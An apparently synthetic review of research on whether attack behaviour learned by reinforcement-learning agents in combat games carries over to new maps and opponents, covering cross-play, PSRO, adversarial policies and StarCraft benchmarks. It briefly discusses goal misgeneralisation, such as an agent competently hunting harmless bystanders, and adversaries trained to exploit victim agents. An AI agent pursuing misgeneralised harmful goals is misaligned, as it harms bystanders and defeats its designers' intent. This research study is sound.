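# Whether aggression learned in one game transfers to new environments and co-players

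## What it means for learned aggression to transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on how well it did, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Researchers often use games as the environment. Many of these games involve tagging, shooting, hunting or capturing other players, and agents have learned to do all of this, in some games well enough to beat human professionals. The question of transfer is whether an agent still attacks, and how well, when it faces unfamiliar players, a different map or a different game. An agent may keep attacking in the new setting but do it less well.

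### How an agent learns to attack

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a laser-tag game in which two agents move about a grid of squares. At each step, an agent receives an *observation*, a small colour image of the 17 squares ahead of it, 2 behind and 10 to either side. It then picks one of ten *actions*. It can turn left or right, step in any of four directions, stand still, fire a beam of light straight ahead, or make one of two moves that combine a step forward with a turn. When an agent hits its rival twice with the beam, it gets a *reward* of 1 point and the rival jumps back to a starting position. A match, or *episode*, lasts 1,000 steps.

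The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. A neural network usually holds it, and the network's output is a probability for every action, given what the agent has seen and done so far. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point received now. The discount matters for aggression because some attacks earn points immediately and others only much later.

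Nobody has to program the agent to attack. At the start it acts more or less at random, and now and then its beam happens to touch a rival twice. Algorithms differ in how they build on such accidents. One of the simpler ones, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from action a in situation s, and after each step moves that estimate a little towards what actually happened:

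Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1, a shot that completes a tag and earns a reward of 1 raises the estimate for firing in that situation to 0.1. Later, the agent is again one turn away from having a rival in its line of fire. Turning now leads to a situation worth 0.1, so the estimate for turning rises to about 0.01. Over millions of steps, the estimates also rise for earlier actions, from aiming back to approaching, until seeing a rival across the map makes the agent more likely to move towards it.

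*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The term also covers agents that learn alongside each other. The main attraction of self-play is that it supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage. But the agent learns everything it knows about fighting from a small group of opponents with their own habits. If they all dodge to the left, aiming left works, and nothing in training reveals that other opponents may dodge differently.

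### What the word "aggression" covers

Aggression in game agents can be defined purely by behaviour, as an action directed at another player that makes that player lose points, position, time or its place in the game. Zapping a rival off the map counts, regardless of what happened inside the network, and so does shooting back at a player who fired first. Picking an apple that a rival was about to reach does not count, even though the rival loses the apple, because otherwise nearly every competitive move would qualify.

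Psychologists use "aggression" more narrowly, and most researchers define it as behaviour intended to harm another person who does not want to be harmed, according to Noba's textbook chapter *Aggression and Violence*. Neither part of this definition fits laser tag very well. The closest human equivalent is probably *instrumental* aggression, which can cause harm without anger or intent to harm, according to the medical review *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression*. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used "aggressiveness" as a label for how often its agents fired a beam, but noted that such simple agents have no internal variables corresponding directly to the factors that social psychologists study.

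Even with a fixed definition, the word "aggression" suggests behaviour that transfers, because we expect an aggressive person to be aggressive at work, in traffic and at home. Whether the same is true of game agents is in dispute. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) uses the term "suggestive definitions" for technical words whose everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes the related point that the way people talk about a machine's abilities influences how general they take those abilities to be. "Rate of beam use" would be a safer term, but using it throughout a long text would make the text nearly unreadable.

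### What might carry over

An agent that has learned laser tag might bring three things to its next game. The first is *fighting skill*, meaning how effective its attacks are. The second is readiness to attack where attacking benefits the agent, and the third is readiness to attack where it does not.

Skill is the easy one to measure, since a win rate or a score will do. For readiness the natural measure is a ratio:

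readiness = attacks ÷ opportunities to attack

The third item takes the same ratio in a game where an attack earns nothing or costs the attacker something.

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes HarvestPatch, an apple-gathering game whose beam covers a patch three squares wide and three deep, stops at walls and players, and needs four steps to recover. An opportunity to fire in this game would be a moment when a rival stands inside the patch and the beam is ready. Leibo and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game. That works for comparing agents on one map, but across maps it combines how readily an agent fires with how often it meets rivals. An agent that fires once at nine out of every ten rivals it meets will register 9 shots in 1,000 steps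 on a map where it has ten meetings, and 90 on a map where it has a hundred. As a baseline, an agent choosing at random among the eight actions in Leibo and colleagues' game would fire on one step in eight.

Skill can also affect the readiness figure. An agent that cannot line up a shot at a fast-moving target may never fire, and so will look peaceful. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in language models. It separates capabilities from *propensities*, or systematic tendencies to behave in a certain way, and warns that tests conflate the two when the situations vary in difficulty. To avoid this, it uses items so easy that ability cannot limit the response. The laser-tag equivalent would be a rival standing still, straight ahead and in range.

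They also point out that more capability keeps improving performance, whereas too much of a tendency can hurt it as badly as too little. An agent that chases every rival it sees may lose to one that attacks selectively. So a falling score alone doesn't show whether readiness to attack rose or fell.

Whether an attack increases an agent's reward can depend on the environment. In laser tag, a hit scores a point immediately. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game of Leibo and colleagues, tagging a rival earns nothing directly, but it removes the rival for a while and leaves the apples to the shooter. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a version in which the rival is gone for 25 steps. Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent collects an apple every 5 steps when alone and every 10 steps when a rival is nearby. Removing the rival then lets the agent collect 5 apples in those 25 steps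 instead of 2.5. If the agent gives up 10 steps of shared collecting to chase the rival, it loses 1 apple, for a net gain of 1.5. If apples were so plentiful that the agent collected one every 5 steps even with a rival nearby, the same chase would lose it 2 apples and gain it none.

An attack can therefore be worthwhile even if tagging scores no points. It is worthwhile when its expected return exceeds that of the best peaceful alternative, or Q(s, attack) > max Q(s, a) over all the other actions. This can be true even when attacking carries a direct penalty. In Cleanup, a public-goods game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also describes, a player loses 1 point for using a penalty beam and the target loses 50, but the beam can also remove a rival from the game for 25 steps, which reduces competition for apples. The clearest test of whether an agent will attack without reward is to pair it with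 a player who competes for nothing and cannot shoot back, because no later gain could then explain an attack.

An agent's readiness to attack and its skill at attacking can transfer separately to a new game, even though training doesn't separate them. Leibo and colleagues observe that an agent often learns which strategic choice to make at the same time as it learns how to carry the choice out, and a single network ends up holding both. In an invented example, an agent meets rivals 100 times in its old game, attacks in 90 of those encounters and wins 80% of the fights, for 72 wins. In a new game it again attacks in 90 of 100 encounters but wins only 20% of the fights, for 18 wins. Its skill fell, but its readiness to attack didn't change. Somebody who looked only at the wins would report that the aggression failed to transfer. Another agent with the same record in the old game might attack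 in just 10 of 100 encounters in the new one and still win 80% of its fights. It would have only 8 wins, fewer than the first agent, because it kept its skill but lost most of its readiness to attack.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may fail to do anything sensible, which they class as a failure of capability generalisation. Or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, for example by still avoiding obstacles but heading for the wrong place. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and consider it more dangerous, because the agent uses its competence to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that hunted harmless bystanders with perfect aim, even though this lowered its own score, would be an example.

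### New players and new environments

A test of transfer can change the other players, the environment (its map, rules, appearance or controls), or both. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperative agents on all four combinations of familiar and new players and environments, and the same combinations can be used to test aggressive agents.

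| | Familiar co-players | New co-players |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment | Laser tag on the training map, against the rivals from training | Laser tag on the training map, against rivals from a separate training run |
| New environment | Laser tag on a larger map with different walls, against the rivals from training | An apple-gathering game where tags earn nothing, against rivals from a separate training run |

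The top left cell is the baseline for measuring any drop. The effect in the bottom right cell isn't simply the sum of the effects in the neighbouring cells, because environment and co-player can interact. *MAESTRO* (2023) points out that a co-player's strengths and weaknesses can depend on the environment. For example, a rival that shoots well at long range is dangerous in an open field but ordinary in a maze.

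A network's input and output format also limits how far the environment can change. The laser-tag network takes in an image of 21 by 20 squares and chooses among ten actions, while the 2017 version of Gathering supplies 16 by 21 squares and accepts eight actions, so a network built for one game does not fit the other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) treat policies as non-transferable between game worlds for this reason in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, a suite of tests with unfamiliar co-players. Unless the two games share a format, researchers have to rebuild and retrain part of the network first.

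Every cell of the grid can be tested with or without retraining. A *zero-shot* test puts the agent into the new situation without what *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls "a fine-tuning or adaptation period", while *fine-tuning* lets the agent go on learning there. A zero-shot test is the stricter test of skill, but its results are harder to interpret for readiness. The agent doesn't learn from the new rewards, so it can't find out that tags no longer earn reward unless something on the screen shows it. If it fires at bystanders, the reason may simply be that the new game looks like laser tag. Fine-tuning lets the agent find out, and the measure is then how quickly its ratio of attacks to opportunities falls compared with an agent that starts the new game from scratch. The comparison is just as important where attacks are rewarded, because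 a beginner would learn to attack there too.

### Where the views part

There are three views of what such tests should show. The narrowest is that learned attacks are tactics for one game and its players. Lanctot and colleagues raise this concern when they describe policies that overfit to the other agents' policies. On this view, the win rate should fall when the co-players or the map change, and there is no reason to expect a general urge to attack. A broader view is that training against many opponents on many maps produces general fighting skill, which the agent uses when attacking is advantageous. The most worrying view is that competition makes agents generally more ready to harm others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) allows for this possibility, since it distinguishes undesirable dispositions from undesirable capabilities and suggests that competitive training could select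 for undesirable traits. The same agent could have both general fighting skill and a general readiness to harm.

The disagreement comes down to a few testable questions. Does the win rate hold up with unfamiliar opponents and teammates, on new maps, and in new games? Does the agent keep attacking players who pose no threat when an attack earns nothing or loses it points? Do the answers differ for agents built on language models, which have already learned a great deal from text before their first game?

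## The view that learned attacks are tactics for one game and its players

The argument for seeing learned attacks as tactics for one game and its players is that training raises the agent's score against the players it meets, and any success against other players is a by-product.

### Why training favours narrow tactics

In game theory, a *best response* is a policy that earns at least as much as any other against the other players' current behaviour. If π is the agent's policy and μ is its rival's, training searches for

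π* = the π that maximises E[return | π, μ]

where E means the average over many matches. As Lanctot and colleagues point out, a rival that never changes is effectively part of the environment, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for a best response to it. But the formula has no term for rivals the agent never meets. A policy that would also beat them scores no higher than one that wouldn't.

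Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can choose between two tactics. An ambush in one corridor catches its training rival in 90% of encounters, because that rival always comes the same way, but catches other players in only 30%. A plain chase catches any player in 80% of encounters. Because the agent trains only against that rival, training will favour the ambush, even though it is 50 percentage points worse than the chase against other players.

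The problem is harder to notice when both players learn at once. In *independent reinforcement learning*, each agent treats the other as part of the environment and adapts to its latest habits, so two agents can develop a style of fighting that works only between them. Each agent's policy also depends on the inputs and controls of its game.

The same selection effect also appears when a language model repeatedly revises a game strategy. *Beyond Static Evaluation (2026)* compares systems that do this. Strategies from one system, ShinkaEvolve, won 78% of games against the five opponents used in development but 34% against five new ones. The gap was much smaller for another system, FAMOU, so its size depends on the method.

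The best-response argument is weaker when applied to readiness to attack. If every player an agent met in training was a rival worth a point, the rules "fire at rivals" and "fire at anything shaped like a player" would have earned the same return, so training would not have favoured either. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect restraint towards harmless strangers.

### Laser tag between strangers

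In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues tested how much their laser-tag agents depended on their training partners. They repeated the same training several times and changed only the *random seed*, a number that affects details such as the agents' early random moves. Each run produced a player 1 and a player 2 that had learned together.

They then paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run, and averaged the two players' combined score over 100 matches. The results form a square matrix. The diagonal cells hold the scores of pairs that trained together, and all other cells hold the scores of strangers. With five runs, for example, there would be 5 familiar pairs and 20 pairs of strangers. If D is the mean of the diagonal cells and O is the mean of the others, the proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

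loss = (D − O) / D

On the small2 map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so the loss, (D − O) / D, was 34.2%. The strangers had trained on the same map, with the same algorithm and rewards. On the larger small4 map, D was 20.15 and O was 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The loss grew as the maps got bigger and the agents could see less of them. Lanctot and colleagues, who call this dependence on training partners *joint-policy correlation*, noticed similar effects with a second learning algorithm.

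They also tested a version of Gathering without tagging. Familiar pairs scored 147.34 and strangers scored 146.89, a loss of 0.3%, which makes it unlikely that the networks were just fragile. The agents depended on familiar partners much more in the game where they fought than in this one, where they could mostly ignore each other.

It is less clear what the strangers in laser tag had lost. The formula above is for games without negative rewards, so a player who gets hit loses no points, and the combined score is the number of tags by both players. On small2, familiar pairs made about 30 tags per match and strangers made about 20. Two equally good strangers would still each win about half of their matches, so the one-third drop in tags doesn't imply a similar drop in win rate.

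The agents may have learned to aim at a partner whose movements were familiar, and so missed players who moved differently. Strangers may also have been better at dodging. Or the agents may have attacked less, either because they were less willing to fire or because they met less often. If half of all meetings ended in a tag, and familiar pairs met 60 times per match but strangers only 40, tags would fall from 30 to 20 with no change in skill or willingness to attack. Lanctot and colleagues published scores and some videos, but no counts of shots or meetings, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

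Researchers still use this kind of matrix. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient (2025)* calls it a "cross-play grid" and fills each cell with the average of 1,000 cooperative games. Agents from ordinary self-play scored very low with partners they hadn't trained with on the more complicated layouts, which have several good solutions. Two training runs can settle on incompatible solutions. Something similar may happen in laser tag, where one pair of agents might fight over the middle of the map and another pair along its edge.

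### Training against a growing mixture of opponents

Lanctot and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is the best reply to the narrow view in their own paper. It still trains best responses, but to a mixture of many opponents. They call the method *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It works as follows:

1. Each player starts with a set containing a single policy, which moves at random.
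2. Every policy in one player's set plays simulated matches against every policy in the other's, and the average scores go into a table.
3. A separate algorithm uses the table to assign a probability to each policy in the sets. Policies that do well get more weight, but every policy keeps a minimum share.
4. Each player trains a new policy. At the start of every match, the method picks an opponent at random according to these probabilities, and that opponent doesn't learn during the match.
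5. The new policies join the sets, and the process repeats from step 2.

If σₖ is the probability of meeting opponent μₖ, the new policy maximises a weighted average:

σ₁ E[return | π, μ₁] + σ₂ E[return | π, μ₂] + …

The mixture changes which tactic works better in the invented example. If the rival that always uses the same corridor makes up 10% of the mixture, the ambush succeeds in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% of encounters, while the chase still succeeds in 80%. The ambush would do better only if that rival made up more than about 83% of the mixture. Independent learning is the extreme case, in which the rival's current policy makes up the whole mixture.

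The minimum share in step 3 keeps old opponents from disappearing. In poker tests, Lanctot and colleagues found that a perfectly prepared opponent could gain the least when 40% of the weight was spread evenly over all policies. With ten policies, each would keep at least a 4% share.

PSRO is slow because each new policy starts from scratch and may have to relearn basic behaviour. For laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues therefore used a parallel version called *deep cognitive hierarchies* (DCH), which fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at the same time. Level 0 moves at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and the levels below. DCH is an approximation to PSRO because the levels exchange copies of their policies only periodically, so an agent often trains against a slightly outdated opponent.

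The table compares independent learning with a ten-level DCH. The scores are the combined scores of both players.

| Game and map | Independent: familiar pairs | Independent: strangers | Loss | DCH: familiar pairs | DCH: strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
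| Gathering without tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |

Specialising in one partner helped agents slightly with that partner but made them much worse with others. On small4, agents that had not trained together made nearly three times as many tags after DCH training as after independent learning. On both laser-tag maps, agents that had trained together made about 7% fewer tags after DCH training, which is roughly consistent with the best-response argument.

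A few levels produced most of the improvement. On small4, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Using the whole mixture of policies during play accounted for some of the benefit on small2, where the loss rose to 14.7% when only the top-level policy played. But on small4 the top-level policy did slightly better alone, with a loss of 11.8%.

So the narrowness of the laser-tag agents came largely from how they had trained. But the strangers in this test were still fairly similar to the training partners, since they had trained with the same method on the same map. We can't infer from the 5.5% loss against them how the agents would do against, say, a human or a hand-written program.

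PSRO also still requires a lot of training. In its standard form, every player needs a full training budget for each new policy. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response (2026)* tries to reduce this requirement by letting the players share one budget.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion (2026)* reports the same trade-off in a game of tag, where two chasers share a point whenever one of them touches a runner. The chasers trained against one fixed runner, then played with an unfamiliar partner or against an unfamiliar runner. Performance dropped sharply for chasers trained with a standard independent method. Those trained with a risk-averse method had scored slightly lower in training, but their performance hardly changed.

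The problem can also go unnoticed during self-play. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, studied a game in which two agents compete to paint and lock the tiles of a 10 × 10 board but don't attack each other. After 8,000 matches of self-play, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 matches, it won 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because each agent kept adapting to the other.

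Singh then replaced the training partner with a random opponent in 20% of matches. Across ten runs, the average win rate against the random opponent rose to 77.1%, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. This is limited evidence of general skill, because the test used the same random opponent that Singh had added to training. The collapse also comes from a single run. Still, the result shows why a stable win rate in self-play is poor evidence that an agent can beat other opponents.

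### Opponents trained to find a weakness

A player that does well against most unfamiliar opponents may still have a weakness that a particular one can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.

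Gleave and colleagues attacked existing agents, or *victims*, that had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. The victims had practised against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, so they had already faced some variety. Gleave and colleagues stopped a victim's learning and trained a new opponent, the *adversary*, against it. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network. It was rewarded only for winning and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as the victim.

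In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its matches as the blocker, while an ordinary blocker won 47% against the same runner. The adversary never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary never stood up in Kick and Defend either.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false reading of its opponent's position, which always showed a typical starting pose. The runner then won 99% of its matches against the adversary, but the same change raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning because seeing its pose put the runner's network into a state that ordinary opponents rarely produced. The attack method worked much less well in a sumo game between four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions for an opponent to observe.

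In Sumo Humans, the adversary loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle it. This victim evidently still attacked an opponent in an unfamiliar pose, but its attack no longer worked. Players normally win at sumo by knocking the opponent over, so the attack isn't evidence of a general readiness to harm. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of its matches, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

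These results support the narrow view only in part. Gleave and colleagues say that their victims were not "coupled" to their training partners in the way Lanctot and colleagues had described, because the victims could beat a range of opponents. They tested the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of matches in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, although they won between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend. Unfamiliar opponents usually failed to defeat a victim unless they had trained specifically to beat it.

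The laser-tag matrix gives an agent's average loss against unfamiliar co-players from similar training runs, whereas testing it against an adversary gives an idea of how badly it could do against the worst unfamiliar co-player. An agent can do well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by training the runner further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. When the runner trained against both, the ordinary blocker still won 57% of matches, up from 48%. A second adversary then learned to beat the retrained runners by lying on the ground and tripping them. The extra training had protected the runners against one opponent, much as the narrow view would predict. But the new adversary had to make physical contact, which may mean the runners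 had become harder to confuse.

More recently, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)* showed that a player doesn't have to be an opponent to expose a weakness in trained fighters. It used a neutral third agent to disrupt them in *StarCraft II*, a war game. Across four battle maps, the fighters' win rates fell from 95–100% to 0–10%.

### StarCraft armies and their one opponent

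Much of the research on team combat uses *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019)*, or SMAC, a set of short *StarCraft II* battles between two armies. A separate learning agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side, and the game controls the other side. Agents are scored by win rate, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

The enemy army in SMAC is very predictable. *SMAClite (2023)* describes a test that varied SMAC's difficulty setting but kept the random seed fixed. Agents that chose random actions got the same rewards at every difficulty level, to at least ten decimal places. The enemy units apparently follow a single order in the map file to advance towards a certain point and attack along the way. That point is usually where the learning team starts, and the order never changes during the battle.

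A team could learn to exploit an enemy that always chases. In one SMAC battle, three units that can shoot from a distance face five that have to get close to attack. The three can win by repeatedly retreating and shooting, a tactic that players call *kiting*. This works well as long as the enemy keeps chasing. A team that has only met chasing enemies has no experience of an enemy that waits behind a wall or splits up to surround the team.

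Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, argue that teams trained on SMAC overfit to the standard enemy and exploit its weaknesses. Their version of the benchmark lets researchers edit the enemy's script, choose at random among several scripts or train both armies by self-play. They also tested teams against edited scripts that the teams had not met in training, and found that the learned policies transferred poorly. *SLICR (2026)* extends the benchmark with enemy teams that have themselves learned to fight, and keeps some of them back for testing.

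In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained teams in SMAX, a similar set of simulated battles, using QMIX and MAPPO, two widely used algorithms for team learning. Teams trained with either algorithm won nearly all their battles against the standard enemy, but their win rates collapsed when the enemy changed its strategy.

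Training under several conditions helped less than it had in laser tag. Teams trained this way won about 60% of battles under familiar conditions and about 20% under new ones. Kim and colleagues also gave MAPPO a component that infers the kind of situation the team is in from the battle's history, but this narrowed the gap only slightly. Their own method, which rewards agents for actions that influence how the enemy later responds, did better on unseen strategies than the methods they compared it with.

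These figures don't isolate the effect of a new opponent, because the conditions can differ in the armies' starting distance as well as in enemy strategy. They still count against the idea that any variety in training will make learned tactics generalise. The results may differ from those in laser tag because the unfamiliar players there came from the same training process as the familiar ones, whereas the new enemies in SMAX followed deliberately different strategies. If so, the number of training opponents matters less than whether they cover the kinds of behaviour the agent will meet later.

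## The view that varied training produces general fighting skill

A more optimistic view is that trained fighters have narrow skills because their training was narrow. An agent that meets enough different opponents on enough different maps can't rely on one memorised answer, so it has to learn to assess each situation and respond to it. On this view, the laser-tag agents did badly with unfamiliar players because they had trained with too little variety, so their failure is weak evidence about what agents can learn.

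### The argument from variety

When the map and the opponent both vary, training searches for

π* = the π that maximises the average of E[return | π, μ, m]

where m is the map, μ is the opponent, and the average runs over all the pairs that occur in training. A trick that works on one map now contributes only a small part of the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memorised route leads to a successful attack in 90% of matches on one map but in only 10% on any other. Watching for the rival and reacting to its movements works in 70% of matches on every map. If training uses only the first map, memorising works better. If it uses the first map and another equally often, the route succeeds in 50% of matches on average, so reacting works better. But an agent that can tell the two maps apart could memorise a route for each, and perhaps it could do the same for ten. The argument therefore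 holds only if there are more maps than the network can memorise, which is why researchers often use a program to generate them. An agent that learns to react will still do worse on the first map than one that memorised it.

McKee and colleagues compared the effects of varied maps and varied co-players in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their games included HarvestPatch and a version of capture the flag. Across the games, agents that trained on program-generated maps did significantly better on maps they had not trained on. They sometimes did worse on the training maps, as in the example above.

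McKee and colleagues found that training with more varied co-players helped less reliably than training on more varied maps, improving performance in some cases but not in others. They varied the agents' behaviour by training larger groups and by adding *intrinsic motivation*, which means internal rewards on top of the game's own score. One possible reason for the difference is that a program can easily generate distinct maps, whereas agents that all learn the same game may end up with similar habits.

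### Choosing the map and the opponent together

Random variety can waste a lot of training on matches that teach the agent nothing. *MAESTRO* describes a method that looks for combinations of map and opponent on which the agent still has a lot to learn. It measures this by *regret*:

regret = the best possible return − the agent's actual return

A map on which nobody could do well has low regret, so the agent doesn't train on it much. The best possible return is usually unknown, so for LaserTag the method estimates regret as the highest return the agent has had on a map minus the return its network currently predicts.

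The regrets below come from an invented example in the paper.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A method that chose the map and the opponent separately would pick map 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. But the regret for that pair is only 0.4. The agent does worse against opponent A on map 1, where its regret is 0.6, and the averages don't show this.

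Training works as follows:

1. The method keeps a group of past versions of the agent as opponents, which no longer learn. Each opponent has its own store of maps on which the agent had high regret against it.
2. Before a match, the method picks an opponent. The one with the highest-regret map in its store gets most of the probability. With ten opponents and the settings used for LaserTag, it would get 91% and each of the others 1%.
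3. In half of all matches, the agent plays on a map from that opponent's store and learns from the result.
4. In the other half, the agent plays on a newly generated map without learning. The method calculates the regret and stores the map if the regret is high enough.
5. From time to time, a copy of the current agent joins the group of opponents.

This version of laser tag is simpler than the one in Lanctot and colleagues' experiments. An agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares in front of it and chooses among five actions. The first tag ends the match, giving the shooter 1 point and the target −1. If time runs out, neither player scores. The training maps were square grids from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, with walls placed randomly on up to half of the squares.

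The researchers compared the method with six others, which combined two ways of choosing maps with three ways of choosing opponents. They trained ten agents with each method, then had agents from different methods play each other on 13 human-designed maps. The agents had not seen these maps or met these opponents before. Agents from the joint method had the highest average return. Agents from ordinary self-play learned faster at first because their policies were updated more often, but they soon fell behind.

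This tournament is a weak test of variety because all seven methods trained on varied maps. For a more relevant comparison, the researchers trained specialists on four of the hand-designed maps, each playing only on its own map. The agent with varied training beat them on those maps, which it had never seen, after the same number of updates. In the invented example above, the specialist had the advantage where it had trained, but here knowing the map apparently helped less than being able to handle an unfamiliar opponent.

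Variety may not fully explain the agents' fighting skill, though. As the opponents improved, the method increasingly selected small maps with many walls, where players meet sooner and more often. The agents may have become better fighters partly because they got more practice.

### Practising with weak and strong players

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, left the map alone and varied only the players. Their method, *ranked policy memory*, starts from the observation that agents which learn together also improve together. A skilled agent therefore rarely practises with a clumsy one. The method stores past policies by score and brings them back:

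1. After each update, it records the agents' score in the training game and saves their policies in a slot for that range of scores.
2. Before half of the training matches, it replaces every player's policy with a saved one. For each player, it first picks a slot at random and then picks a policy from that slot.
3. The current policy learns from the resulting matches.

Picking the slot first prevents low-scoring policies from dominating the draws. In one game, the memory ended up with more than 600 of them. If it also held only 20 high-scoring policies, a random draw from the whole memory would produce a high-scoring one about 3% of the time. If each group had one slot, picking the slot first would produce one half the time.

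Qiu and colleagues tested the method with unfamiliar players in six Melting Pot games. They report that it improved on MAPPO, the algorithm it builds on, by up to about 402% on average. That would be about five times MAPPO's score, but such percentages become very large when the baseline is close to zero, and several comparison methods did little better than random play in some games. The result is also based on only three training runs per game.

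Adding the slots greatly raised the method's score, from 0.22 to 0.76, in Pure Coordination, where players score by collecting the same resource as each other. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it raised the score only slightly, from 9.78 to 10.56. But when Qiu and colleagues made the slots much too wide in that game, the score fell to 4.24.

None of the six games is a combat game, and the best reply to the unfamiliar players differs a great deal between them.

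| Game | How the unfamiliar players behave | What scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | They give way | Take advantage of them |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | They nearly always cooperate | Defect |
| Clean Up | They clean the river and eat no apples | Eat apples and never clean |
| Stag Hunt | They hunt the stag, which takes two players | Hunt the stag with them |
| Pure Coordination | One player always wants the same resource | Keep coordinating |
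| Rational Coordination | One player always wants the same resource, and some resources are worth more | Coordinate, on a valuable resource where possible |

An agent that always exploited others would do well in Chicken and badly in Stag Hunt. But Qiu and colleagues trained separate agents for each game, so high scores in both don't show that a single agent can tell when to exploit and when to cooperate.

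### Chasers that prepare for an unreliable partner

An agent can also learn to work with unfamiliar partners without training with many of them. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* describes a method called SRPO, which makes an agent cautious about what its partner will do. In the game of Tag described earlier, ordinary training often produced *free-riding*, where one chaser leaves most of the work to the other. This does no harm when the other chaser works hard, but two free-riders from different training runs fail to catch the runner when they are paired.

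A cautious agent judges each choice by imagining that its partner might behave worse than usual:

value = the minimum over q of { E[return | q] + (1/τ) KL(q, p) }

Here p is how the partner actually behaves and q is the imagined behaviour. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far q departs from p, and τ sets how cautious the agent is. If τ is close to zero, even a small departure adds a large penalty, so the minimum stays near the partner's real behaviour. If τ is large, the agent plans for nearly the worst possible partner.

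In an invented example, τ = 1 and the chaser's partner drives the runner towards a corner 90% of the time. Waiting in the corner earns the chaser 10 points if the partner does this and nothing otherwise, an average of 9. Chasing the runner directly earns 8 whatever the partner does, so an ordinary agent would wait. The cautious agent evaluates waiting as if the partner never helps. Waiting then earns nothing, and the penalty for departing from the partner's real behaviour adds ln(1/0.1), for a total value of about 2.3. Chasing is still worth 8, so the cautious agent chases.

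Searching through all possible partners would take far too much computation, so a second network replaces the partner during training. This network is trained to lower the agent's return, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the real partner.

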